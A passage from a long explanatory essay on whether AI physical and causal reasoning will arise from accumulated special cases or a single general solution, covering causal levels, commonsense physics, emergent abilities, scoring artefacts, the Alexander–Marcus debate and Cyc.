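# Physical and causal understanding in AI: accumulation from special cases or a single general solution

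## What physical and causal understanding is, and what is in dispute

Physical reasoning means working out what objects and materials will do, or did, from seeing them or hearing them described. Causal understanding means knowing what would change if one altered something, not just what tends to occur together. People rely on both all day, mostly without noticing. Researchers have long tried to give computers the same abilities. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus trace the effort to 1959 and to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence".

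A person carrying an open cup of coffee across a room knows that the coffee will spill if the cup tips too far, and that a small tilt is safe when the cup is half full. She knows that coffee will drip through a hole in the bottom however level she holds the cup, that she can walk faster with a lid on, and that she can swing an empty cup by the handle. She also knows that the coffee will move with the cup, and that its surface will slosh briefly and then go flat once she puts the cup down. She learned this without solving any equations, and she would be just as sure of it with a mug she had never seen before.

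Little of this knowledge is specific to coffee. Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue, in *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information*, trace such expectations to four principles: matter moves continuously; contents cannot pass through the material of their container; container and contents can change shape only within limits; and gravity keeps the contents of an upright open container from leaving through the top. A lid keeps the contents in when gravity would not, which is why she can tilt a covered cup. A hole matters only if the contents fit through it, so the leaking cup would still carry sugar cubes. In one of their examples, someone traps a beetle in a cup by putting a hand over the top. A reader can follow that story without knowing what kind of animal a beetle is.

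### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

Suppose the carrier now wonders whether a lid would help. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised the usual way of sorting such questions. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) distinguishes three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Researchers still use this division, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls the corresponding activities seeing, doing and imagining.

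At the level of association, one observes. For example, someone watches people in an office carry coffee and notes who has a lid and who spills. These observations give P(y | x), the probability of an outcome y (a spill) given that one sees x (a lid). An intervention sets the variable from outside, "overriding its natural causes", in the words of *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). In the coffee example, someone gives everyone a lid, whatever each person would have chosen. Pearl writes the resulting probability of a spill as P(y | do(x)).

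The two probabilities can differ a great deal. In an invented example, 200 people carry coffee, 100 with full cups and 100 with half-full ones. Most people with full cups take a lid, and most with half-full cups don't. The lids have a drinking hole, so a covered cup can still spill.

| | With lid | Without lid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full cups that spill | 20 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| Half-full cups that spill | 0 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
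| All cups, as observed | 20 of 100 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |
| All cups, if everyone gets the same treatment | 25 of 200 (12.5%) | 55 of 200 (27.5%) |

An observer who records only lids and spills finds that covered cups spill more often, because people put lids on the cups most likely to spill. Covering every cup would nevertheless cut the number of spills from 34 to 25, and taking every lid away would raise it to 55. (The last row assumes that nothing besides fullness influences both the choice of a lid and the chance of a spill.)

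A counterfactual concerns a single case that has already happened. The coffee spilled from an open cup this morning, and we want to know whether it would have spilled with a lid on. Pearl writes this as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was in fact y′. We cannot get the answer from the last row of the table, because the spill is itself evidence about what else happened that morning, such as that a colleague may have knocked her elbow. We have to keep the knock and change only the lid, and a hard enough knock would have emptied the covered cup too. Pearl points out that civil courts ask a question of the same form when they decide whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's action.

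Physical reasoning and causal understanding overlap heavily, but a system can have some of the first with little of the second. For example, a program could become good at detecting coffee spills from wet sleeves without being able to infer that drying a sleeve doesn't undo the spill.

People seem to use the same knowledge to answer all three kinds of question. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) gives the example of a photograph of a diver in mid-air. A viewer infers that there is a pool below the edge of the picture, expects a splash in the next second or two, and immediately knows what would happen if the pool were empty. Oh attributes these inferences to a world model, an internal representation that predicts how a situation will develop, often given a particular action. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) suggests that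 a household robot would need something similar to follow a request to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile, since the request doesn't explain how cups break.

Oh warns that researchers use the term "world model" inconsistently. Some mean an explicit model, a component that takes the present state s_t and a proposed action a_t and returns a probability for each possible next state, p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). A planner can run such a component forward over several steps and compare the predicted results of different actions before trying any of them. Others mean an implicit model, in which a network has learned regularities that help it predict but has no separate component that a planner could run. Two people who agree that a system has a world model may therefore mean quite different things.

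### How commonsense physics differs from solving physics problems

A textbook problem about the coffee cup would give the cup's dimensions, the volume of liquid and the hand's acceleration, and ask for the height of the wave. Ernest Davis of New York University has spent much of his career explaining why everyday physical reasoning differs from solving such problems. In *Commonsense Physical Reasoning in Humans and Machines*, Davis (2023) calls knowledge commonsense if people learn it from experience, mostly by about age seven, and share it so widely that nobody has to explain it.

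The largest difference is in how much the reasoner knows. Zeng and Davis (2022), in *Physical Reasoning in an Open World*, call a problem closed-world when its statement lists every relevant object and every outside event. In the most closed problems, the starting situation and the laws are complete and exact, and the task is to compute what happens next, as the physics engines in video games do. Everyday problems are often open-world. In one of their examples, an airline loses a locked duffel bag containing clothes and a tube of toothpaste, and the bag turns up three days later at the wrong airport. Nobody can reconstruct its journey, but the owner can still be sure that the clothes are inside and would not be surprised to find toothpaste all over them.

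Reasoning from limited knowledge also means declining to draw some conclusions. If someone leaves an open cup of coffee on a desk for an hour, a closed-world program concludes that the coffee is still there because the problem doesn't mention anyone drinking it, but a sensible person would not draw that conclusion.

Everyday life also involves many materials and processes. In an ordinary kitchen, Davis finds hard solids, soft solids, powders, liquids, light and fire, and many processes, from kneading to dissolving. In *Physical reasoning*, Davis (2006) estimates that an ordinary person knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of physical categories, qualities and phenomena. At that time, the researchers who write such knowledge as logical formulas had studied fewer than a dozen physical domains in any depth.

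People also reason about everyday physical situations without being given the equations. Davis observes that most cooks do not know the physical chemistry of a frying egg, but they know that the egg stays in the pan when they lift the pan and that it gets easier to pick up as it cooks. Even well-understood laws may be the wrong tool. Davis and colleagues consider someone shaking a closed can, half full of sand, up and down. A simulation would need the shape and position of every grain and would have to trace every collision, while a single rule about closed containers is enough to establish that the sand stays in the can.

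Rough knowledge makes predictions ambiguous. In *Commonsense Physics*, Forbus (1988) describes programs that record only whether the coffee in a cup is rising or falling, not its exact level. Such programs often list several possible futures without choosing among them. Forbus thinks this is frequently good enough. For example, a household robot may go ahead and cook supper if it can find no way for its plan to burn the house down. A list of possible futures is less helpful when the outcome depends on a number, such as whether a particular jolt will spill the coffee.

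People also use the same knowledge in several ways. Someone who knows that coffee stays in a sealed cup can use that rule to predict where the coffee will be, or to infer from an empty cup that somebody opened it or that the seal was bad. Such rules seem obvious, but writing them down formally takes a lot of work. The container theory of Davis and colleagues has 72 axioms and 78 definitions, and one proof takes 300 steps to show that, in suitable circumstances, an agent can drop a small object into an open container and pull its hand out, leaving the object inside.

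Human performance is an imperfect standard. Davis reports that people make mistakes when asked to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, or of a pendulum bob after someone cuts the string. They do much better when given a bucket and told to place it where it will catch the bob. The same person can apparently pass or fail a test of the same physics, depending on how the experimenter poses the question.

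### The systems that supply the evidence

Most of the evidence on machines comes from four kinds of AI system. All four use neural networks, programs with very many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a body of examples or earn a reward. Researchers then measure the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. A task is out-of-distribution when it falls outside the range of situations, or combinations of situations, that the training data covered. Davis gives the example of a self-driving car that was trained in one city and may not work in another.

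Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, then usually train it further on instructions and on problems with checkable answers. Such a model's only information about coffee comes from written descriptions. A physical question is out-of-distribution for the model when its training text contains nothing sufficiently similar. Many writers have described a cup with a hole in it, but probably few have described one with three holes at different heights, two of them plugged with sugar cubes. Outsiders can seldom check whether the training text includes a similar case, because developers rarely publish it.

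A vision-language model also takes in images or video clips, and answers in words. Its training data include pictures paired with text. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the building blocks. CLIP learns which text belongs with which image, and PaLM-E converts visual information into a form that a language model can process alongside words. A question can be out-of-distribution for a vision-language model because of how the scene looks (a glass cup against the light, a camera on the floor), even when the physics is ordinary. Some properties also can't be determined from an image, whatever the model's training. Gao and colleagues note that an image can reveal an object's shape while its mass and friction remain uncertain.

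Video-predicting models learn from recorded footage to generate the next frames, sometimes guided by a written description or an action. According to *PhiZero* (2026), most of them represent change as change in pixels. *PhiZero*'s own model first encodes the change in a compact set of discrete symbols, then renders it as video. For video-predicting models, out-of-distribution cases are objects, motions or combinations that are missing from the footage. For example, many videos show people pouring coffee into cups, but presumably few show cups without a bottom, so a tester can have a model generate that scene and check where the coffee goes.

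A robot policy is a program that turns an instruction, camera images and other sensor readings into movements. Developers train policies on demonstrations recorded with various robots, simulated practice and feedback from real attempts. Gao and colleagues write that a learned skill may fail when the task, the environment or the robot's body changes. A policy that recognises a new cup may still grip it badly, and one arm may be unable to reach where another can. Failures are also harder to interpret than a wrong answer in a quiz. If the gripper closes and misses the cup, the estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been a poor choice, or the command may have come too late.

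The four are becoming less distinct. For instance, some robot policies start from a vision-language model and inherit its knowledge along with its gaps.

### The dispute

All of these systems get some physical and causal questions right and fail on others that people find easy. The dispute is over whether such partial skills will multiply and merge until few gaps remain, or whether failures will persist until someone finds a general way of modelling the world.

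Scott Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, and Gary Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, took opposite sides on this question in 2022. Forecasters need an answer because it determines whether they can extrapolate from today's scores. *QuantiPhy* (2025) reports that on PhysBench, a test of physical understanding for vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024, score around 60%, while people score about 95%. Later models might climb steadily to 95%. If Alexander is right, the real gap in physical understanding would be closing too, and extending the trend would give a rough date for a robot that can carry coffee through a stranger's kitchen. If Marcus is right, the climb would show how many of the test's situations the models cover, and the date would depend on a discovery for which nobody has a trend line.

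## What "gradual" and "a single general solution" mean

What an ability consists of and how it grows are separate questions. The finished ability could be many parts that each handle a special case, meaning a limited class of situations, or it could be one mechanism that handles familiar and unfamiliar situations by the same procedure. Growth is gradual if it comes in many small steps on a stated measure, and discontinuous if a single step delivers as much as the earlier trend would have delivered in many years. Because these questions are separate, we can't safely infer from a steady climb in PhysBench scores that Alexander is right, or from a sudden leap that Marcus is.

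Either answer to one question can go with either answer to the other:

| | Grows gradually | Jumps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many parts | A language model picks up thousands of narrow skills at different times | An image generator can draw a small blue triangle once it has mastered colour |
| One mechanism | Weather forecasts improve by about a day per decade | A network becomes able to add numbers longer than any in its training |

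### An example of each combination

If a model learns thousands of small skills at scattered moments in training, its average score across them will rise smoothly even though it learns each one suddenly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined copies of language models saved at many points during training. They found that a model learns a small skill, such as continuing a repeated sequence, quite suddenly, at a moment that varies from one training run to the next.

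The same kind of parts can produce a jump if a task needs all of them at once. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small image generators on pictures of single shapes. Each shape was a circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight possible combinations. The training pictures covered four of them: the large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one property. The hardest of the other four was the small blue triangle, which differs in at least two properties from everything in the training set.

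The generator drew roughly correct shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the training data, but it kept colouring most things red until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, it learned to use blue in combinations that differed from the training set by one property. It managed the small blue triangle only around the fortieth, when its score on that picture rose sharply. The score rose because the generator, which already had the size and shape roughly right, now got the colour right too, not because it had gained a general ability.

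Okawa and colleagues calculate that if a model has the same chance p of learning each of n parts at every time step, and learns them independently, the probability that it has learned all of them by step t is (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. With ten parts and a 10% chance per step, the model has learned 6.5 parts on average after 10 steps and 9.6 after 30, while its chance of having learned all ten rises from about 1% to about 65%. The calculation assumes that a model never forgets a part, which isn't always true. In another of their experiments, further training on new combinations overwrote what the generator had already learned about colour and shape.

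Parts can also be learned without ever combining. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) reviews experiments in which people learned that A goes with B and that B goes with C, yet remained poor at linking A with C. In other experiments, a little evidence connecting two separately learned structures quickly made many inferences possible. Forecasters who count parts may therefore expect the jump too early.

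Weather forecasting comes close to using a single general mechanism, but it has improved slowly. Its models integrate the atmosphere's equations of motion (*Climbing down Charney's ladder*), and the same equations apply to a calm day and to a storm unlike any on record. Bauer et al. (2015) report that skill at forecasting 3 to 10 days ahead had been growing by about one day per decade, so a 6-day forecast had become as accurate as a 5-day forecast was ten years before. *Climbing down Charney's ladder* attributes most of the gain to the steady growth of computing power. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, a notice from the European forecasting centre ECMWF, says the progress rarely made scientific headlines because it was gradual.

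For a single mechanism that arrives suddenly, the clearest example comes from arithmetic. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks with one layer learned the training lengths perfectly and still failed at 40 digits, however wide the researchers made them. When the researchers added layers, highly successful networks appeared abruptly at a depth of three. A network that adds correctly beyond its training lengths has presumably learned something like the procedure for carrying digits. (The evidence for this is its answers, not its inner workings, and five extra digits is a modest test.)

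The shape of a performance curve is thus weak evidence about the mechanism behind it. If physical reasoning in AI improved suddenly, the cause could be a general way of modelling the world, or the last missing part of a large collection of specific abilities, such as keeping track of objects that are out of sight. If it improved slowly, a general mechanism might already be at work and need only more data or computing power.

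### Robustness and distance from a general solution

A better test is to change the situation and check whether the system still succeeds. Some changes from the training situations leave the underlying causes intact, such as using a new mug, while others alter them in a knowable way, such as adding a lid. A system is robust if it stays correct under both kinds of change. To quantify robustness, a tester has to list the changes that count, measure the success rate under each, and report either the average rate or the lowest.

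A robot's average success rate across changed conditions can be much higher than its worst. A robot might deliver coffee successfully 98% of the time with a new mug, 95% in dim light, 87% on a wet floor and never with a cup that has a hole in it, because it fails to notice the hole. Its average over the four changes is 70% and its worst is zero. If the tester weights the changes by how often they occur in real kitchens, the leaky cup will hardly count and the average will rise above 90%. Calling the robot "robust" therefore means little until someone states which changes were tested, how they were weighted and whether the figure is an average or a minimum.

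Weather forecasting shows a similar gap in practice, where even a method built on universal equations can perform unevenly from place to place. *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* reports that one-day temperature forecasts improved between 1985 and 2020 for countries at every income level. Yet in 2011–2020, forecasts for low-income countries were only as accurate, on average, as forecasts for high-income countries had been about 17 years earlier.

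Robustness is one part of how close a system is to a general solution. We can reasonably measure that closeness in at least three ways: by the share of cases the system solves, the range of changes under which it still works, and the amount of new training it needs for each new case. Three hypothetical robots show how these measures can give different results.

| | Ordinary requests completed | Listed changes survived | Demonstrations needed for a new kind of container |
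| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot A | 95 of 100 | 3 of 10 | 400 |
| Robot B | 80 of 100 | 8 of 10 | 400 |
| Robot C | 60 of 100 | 5 of 10 | 5 |

Robot A has practised nearly everything that people commonly ask for. Robot B makes more mistakes on an ordinary day but copes when the kitchen changes. Robot C is the weakest now but the easiest to extend. Someone who expects special cases to add up will look at the first column and think that Robot A is nearly finished, while someone who expects failures to persist will look at the second or third and could reasonably conclude that it has barely started.

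Okawa and colleagues' image generators show the disagreement in a real system. Between roughly the twentieth and fortieth pass, a generator could draw seven of the eight combinations. It was almost done by share of cases but only halfway by range of changes, because it could draw pictures that differed from its training set in one property but not in two.

The third measure varied widely even within this tiny world. Adding about 10 pictures of one combination was enough for a generator to learn to change colours, but it learned to change shapes only after the number of examples passed a threshold. In another experiment, one value of a property appeared only on small triangles in the training set. The generator then drew small triangles when the researchers asked for small circles, and extra training on the missing combinations did not fix this. By the third measure, that generator was further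 from a general solution than its share of solved cases would suggest.

However, nobody should expect the third measure to reach zero, because even a person who picks up an unfamiliar mug needs a moment to feel how heavy and slippery it is. A fair comparison would count only the examples a system needs beyond those any reasoner would need to learn the new object's properties.

### How a score can create or hide a jump

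Even after choosing what to measure, a tester can make the same progress look smooth or sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest example, in which a hidden score rises smoothly with model size but the benchmark records only whether the score exceeds a pass mark. The reported ability jumps from 0 to 1 when the score passes that mark, although nothing special happens to the model at that point.

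Long tasks have the same effect without any explicit pass mark. Suppose that fetching a cup of coffee takes a robot 20 steps, that each step succeeds independently with probability p, and that one failure ruins the task. The robot then succeeds with probability p^20, which is about 12% when each step is 90% reliable, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. A tester who counts delivered cups would therefore see the robot go from usually failing to usually working, even though the reliability of each step rose by only nine percentage points.

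Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task that a system can complete with a given chance of success s, which is roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, a system that is 90% reliable per step can complete a task of about 7 steps, rising to about 69 steps at 99% and nearly 700 at 99.9%. Gains that look negligible on a single-step test can therefore make a large difference on long tasks.

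The formula assumes that reliability stays constant, and Sinha and colleagues tested that assumption. They gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% on the whole task within 15 turns. This was partly because the models became less accurate as they went along. When the researchers planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more errors afterwards. Larger models still showed this effect, but models that write out their reasoning before answering did not. In a related test in 2025, which required many steps in a single turn, the reasoning version of GPT-5 managed more than 2,100.

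Dependence between steps can also raise the success rate. If a robot fails at every step in kitchens with a wet floor and never fails elsewhere, then 90% reliability per step means 90% success on the whole task, not 12%. A robot that can correct some of its mistakes, for example by nudging a cup back into place, will also succeed more often than the formula predicts, though other mistakes, such as spilling coffee, can't be undone.

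An average score can hide changes in its parts. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the easy questions first improved and then got worse, while performance on the hard questions first got worse and then improved. The two trends cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply only when performance on the easy questions began to improve again.

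Progress that is smooth when plotted against model size can look like a jump when plotted against time if developers release few models and make each much larger than the last. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI let outsiders query four models of its GPT-3 family. The largest had 175 billion parameters, 26 times as many as the next largest, which had 6.7 billion.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

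These points about scoring were at the centre of an argument over language models that began in 2022. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that one cannot predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. (Researchers also use the word in another sense. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some apply it to any ability that a model was not explicitly trained to have, whether or not it appeared suddenly.)

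Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. Their argument is the 20-step calculation with tokens (the pieces of text a model outputs one at a time) in place of steps. If the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size, the chance of getting every token in a long answer right will stay near zero and then rise sharply.

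They tested this on arithmetic problems with the GPT-3 family. When they scored answers as right or wrong, the ability to do four-digit addition seemed to appear suddenly. When they counted how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the small models did better than chance. These models had scored zero earlier partly because the tests were short, since a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

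Schaeffer and colleagues then found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities in image networks that had been improving smoothly, just by imposing cutoffs. They concluded that some claimed jumps were artefacts, but did not rule out real ones in language models.

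Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some sudden improvements that remained when the scoring changed. They trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. On eight of twelve tests, including HellaSwag, in which models choose the most likely continuation of an everyday event, performance improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the two sets of exam questions, the researchers also tracked the probability that a model assigned to the correct option. This continuous measure also began to rise only at that point.

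After the threshold, though, Du and colleagues found that scores rose gradually rather than jumping. A forecaster who extrapolated from models on the flat part of the curve would still fail to predict the rise.

The addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues complicate both positions. The researchers trained the same network hundreds of times with different random starting values. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one for networks that could add longer numbers and one for those that mostly couldn't. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the proportion of successful runs rose fairly smoothly once success was possible. So each network either had the ability or lacked it, but the chance of having it changed gradually with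 size.

Zhao and colleagues saw similar clusters in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after they partly reset it 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. The copies in the two clusters differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in multiple-choice format. That difference is real, but a jump in exam scores that comes from learning the format is weak evidence of subject knowledge.

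In the newest reply, Baherwani and colleagues avoid the scoring rule almost entirely by plotting the probability that a model assigns to the correct next token in a single example. This probability stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The rise coincided with changes in several attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses. When they transplanted the later attention patterns of 16 heads into the earlier copy, it gained most of the ability at once. This is good evidence that something inside the model had changed. But the models were small, with at most 410 million parameters, and the jumps occurred during training, whereas the original claims were about jumps from smaller models to larger ones.

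*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in behaviour but not all. It says it is still an open question which jumps reflect a real change of mechanism.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that forecasters extrapolate both the chance that a training run produces the ability and how well the successful runs perform. This is hard to do from published results, because researchers usually plot only one run per model size. If the next model succeeds at a physical task that its predecessor failed, outsiders often won't be able to tell whether its developers crossed a threshold or got a lucky run.

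## The argument that special cases add up

Alexander's case begins with a pattern he had noticed in arguments about AI. In *My Bet*, a post from 2022, he describes it as a cycle. Someone releases an impressive system, critics find easy questions that it gets wrong, a bigger system answers those questions a year or two later, and the critics find slightly harder ones. His later exchange with Marcus turned this observation into an argument with three premises:

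1. Each generation of models fixes most of the failures that critics found in the one before.
2. Human world-modelling itself consists of layers of pattern-matching, so people have no separate ingredient that the models lack.
3. Nobody has identified a point at which the improvement must stop.

If all three are true, larger systems of the same kind could keep improving until they reason about as well as people do. Alexander said he was close to 50-50 on whether pattern-matching grows into world-modelling, and his main complaint was that Marcus seemed to have ruled it out.

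### Do newer models fix old failures?

Alexander's evidence was a set of 15 prompts that Marcus had published, some of them with Davis. GPT-2 had failed nine, and the original GPT-3 the other six. Alexander gave all 15 to a later version of GPT-3. By his count, it got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strict the marking is, and four and a half of the six.

Some of the gains involved everyday physics. Asked how to get a dining table through a narrow doorway, the original GPT-3 had suggested sawing the door in half, while the later version suggested taking the legs off the table. But the later version wrote that a third of a litre stays in a water bottle after it breaks and all the water comes out. In 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly.

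This evidence is weaker than it looks. Marcus chose the prompts because older models had failed them. Suppose two equally good models each fail a random 30% of easy questions. If a critic collects 15 questions that one model failed, the other will answer about ten of them correctly and look like a big improvement. Only fresh questions can show whether a newer model is better.

Readers of the GPT-4 post also pointed out that the prompts had been online for years and could have been in GPT-4's training data. One replied that the web pages mostly contained the wrong answers, so training on them wouldn't obviously help. Another had reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. That result is encouraging, but the test was very small.

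The premise is probably true anyway, and Marcus largely grants it in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He accepts that AI systems have become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but denies that they have gained the cognitive models of the world that they lacked.

Alexander himself explains why fixing failures can't settle that point. ELIZA, an early chatbot, would answer "Hello" with "Hello" even an hour into a conversation. A programmer could easily have fixed this in an ELIZA 2.0, which would still have had nothing like human intelligence. One commenter on the GPT-4 post suggested a better test, arguing that if some kinds of problem will stay hard for these models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that successive generations keep struggling with.

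### Do people do anything different?

Alexander suspects that people have world models only in a loose sense. On his account, the brain starts by predicting simple patterns and adds layers that predict them better, until some of the layers work roughly like formal logic. When he asked a five-year-old the questions he had given GPT-3, she scored 73% and GPT-3 scored 63%. He points out that five-year-olds aren't missing a part of the brain that adults have, and asks whether this child had a world model.

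Testing one child shows very little. On 15 questions, the two percentages correspond to 11 and 9.5 right answers, a difference of 1.5. A child who gets 11 of 15 right might have a long-run success rate anywhere from about 48% to 89%. The comparison was also unfair to GPT-3, because the questions were ones its predecessors had failed, and nobody had picked them to be hard for children. Similar scores also needn't come from similar processes, since the child had probably seen a few thousand spills and breakages at most and had read almost nothing.

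His other evidence comes from adults and from the brain. The psychologist A. R. Luria told Uzbek peasants that all bears in snowy places are white, then asked what colour the bears were in a snowy place they had never visited. They would not say. Alexander takes this to mean that people learn logical reasoning from their culture. However, one peasant added that he would believe an old man who had been there and seen a white bear, which sounds more like a high standard of evidence than an inability to reason. The interviews also tested verbal logic rather than physical understanding, and the peasants no doubt knew what happens to water in a cracked jug.

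The evidence from the brain is more relevant but can support either side. When one area of the brain dies, another can often take over its job, which suggests to Alexander that the areas start out much alike and that training makes them different. That fits layered pattern-matching, but it would also fit a cortex that uses one general mechanism throughout for modelling the world. He adds that the five million years or so since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees seem long enough to enlarge a brain but too short to redesign it. If so, enlarging an existing design was enough to produce human reasoning. But today's AI models may not resemble that design.

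### Is intelligence mostly content?

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 summary of his position, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson instead writes that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees because language and free hands let them accumulate insights through culture. He was arguing with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether one team could discover a way of thinking so powerful that its AI would soon outperform the rest of the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely. He expected future machines to owe their broad abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", with general design insights as minor additions.

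Hanson draws his reasons mostly from the history of innovation. He says that most of the economic value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that most successes in AI have come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he discusses Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart understood the key ideas of modern computing long before almost anyone else, yet his team never became radically productive. Hanson argues that this is because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

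If Hanson is right, a robot that handles cups well will do so mainly because it knows a lot about cups. But general trends in innovation may be a poor guide to physical reasoning. Physics is the standard example of a subject in which a few ideas cover a huge number of cases, as the equations behind weather forecasts do. Hanson's claim also doesn't explain how a machine would acquire such specific knowledge, and the longest attempt to supply it by hand went badly.

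### Why writing the cases by hand stalled

Douglas Lenat began that attempt, a project called Cyc, in 1984. He had concluded from an earlier program that machines learn slowly because they know so little. Lenat (1995) explains in *CYC* that his team would "prime the pump" by writing about a million commonsense axioms, after which Cyc would learn the rest largely by reading, starting in the mid-1990s. The axioms included the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. The obituary *Douglas B. Lenat* mentions another, that you hold a coffee cup with the open end up when you drink from it.

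Lenat writes that philosophers had spent four millennia on problems such as time, space and causality, and that his team chose to write small theories that together covered the common cases rather than look for "a single, general solution". He compares the theories to the plates in a suit of armour, each stiff and simple, with individually made joints between them.

Cyc never began to learn rapidly. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes the writer Yuxi Liu, who puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and calls the project a failure. These figures allow a rough check on Lenat's theory that knowing more makes learning faster. By 1995 his team had entered about a million axioms in a person-century, or 10,000 per person-year. The rate over the whole project was about 15,000. The counts may not be strictly comparable, but the work did not get dramatically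 faster as the knowledge base grew thirtyfold.

Everyday rules have exceptions, and someone has to write those too. One of Cyc's axioms was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. This fails in the dark and during heart surgery, so the team had to record the circumstances in which each rule applied. Wolfram (2023) draws a different lesson in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calling Cyc a magnificent experiment that showed the need for frameworks beyond logic alone.

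A plan limited to physics made even less progress. In 1978 Patrick Hayes proposed that a committee write down everything ordinary people know about the physical world, with each member taking one cluster of ideas, such as liquids or support. According to *The Naive Physics Perplex* (Davis, 1998), the committee never met, and no more than about a dozen researchers did the kind of work Hayes had in mind. Those who tried found it hard to decide what to write. Hayes once spent two hours debating whether a picture hanging on a wall is "in" the room.

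Davis also shows how the cases multiply. In one example, a gardener protects a delicate plant from the wind by tying it to a stake. Most people can say what would happen if she only stood the stake on the soil, tied the string to the stake but not to the plant, or used a cobweb instead of string. Davis lists about twenty such variations, and the list could go on indefinitely. Researchers therefore turned to microworlds, which they planned to merge later. Each microworld is a precise theory of a small range of events, such as the cutting of solid objects. When a colleague pointed out that machines might learn this material instead, Davis found the idea "too terrifying to contemplate".

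Later researchers chose learning, and *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) explains why it went further. People can add knowledge by hand only as fast as they can write it, while learned knowledge grows with computing power, which has become exponentially cheaper. Sutton argues that building in human knowledge helps at first, but later stops bringing improvement and may even hold back progress. In the 1970s, for example, speech recognition programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more computation. Much the same happened in computer vision, chess and Go.

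Chess and Go are imperfect evidence about physical tasks such as kitchen work, because their rules are exact and complete, which lets a program play itself millions of times on a computer. The speech and vision examples are closer, since those programs had to learn from messy recordings of the world. But Sutton grants that vision networks still have some built-in structure, such as convolution, which makes a network look for the same pattern everywhere in an image.

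Both sides can find support in Sutton. He wants researchers to build in only general methods of learning, which sounds like support for a general solution. But he also thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should stop seeking simple theories of things such as space and objects. A single learning procedure can therefore produce a huge collection of special cases, which is roughly what Alexander expects.

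### How many small skills can make a smooth curve

The average loss of language models falls smoothly under scaling, which means adding data, parameters or computation without changing the design. Skills learned one at a time can still add up to a smooth curve, and Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) derive its shape in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, or "quanta", each of which the model either has or lacks, and that models learn the most useful skills first. They also assume that the k-th most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), with a positive. Each new skill then lowers the average loss by less than the one before, so the curve flattens as the model grows.

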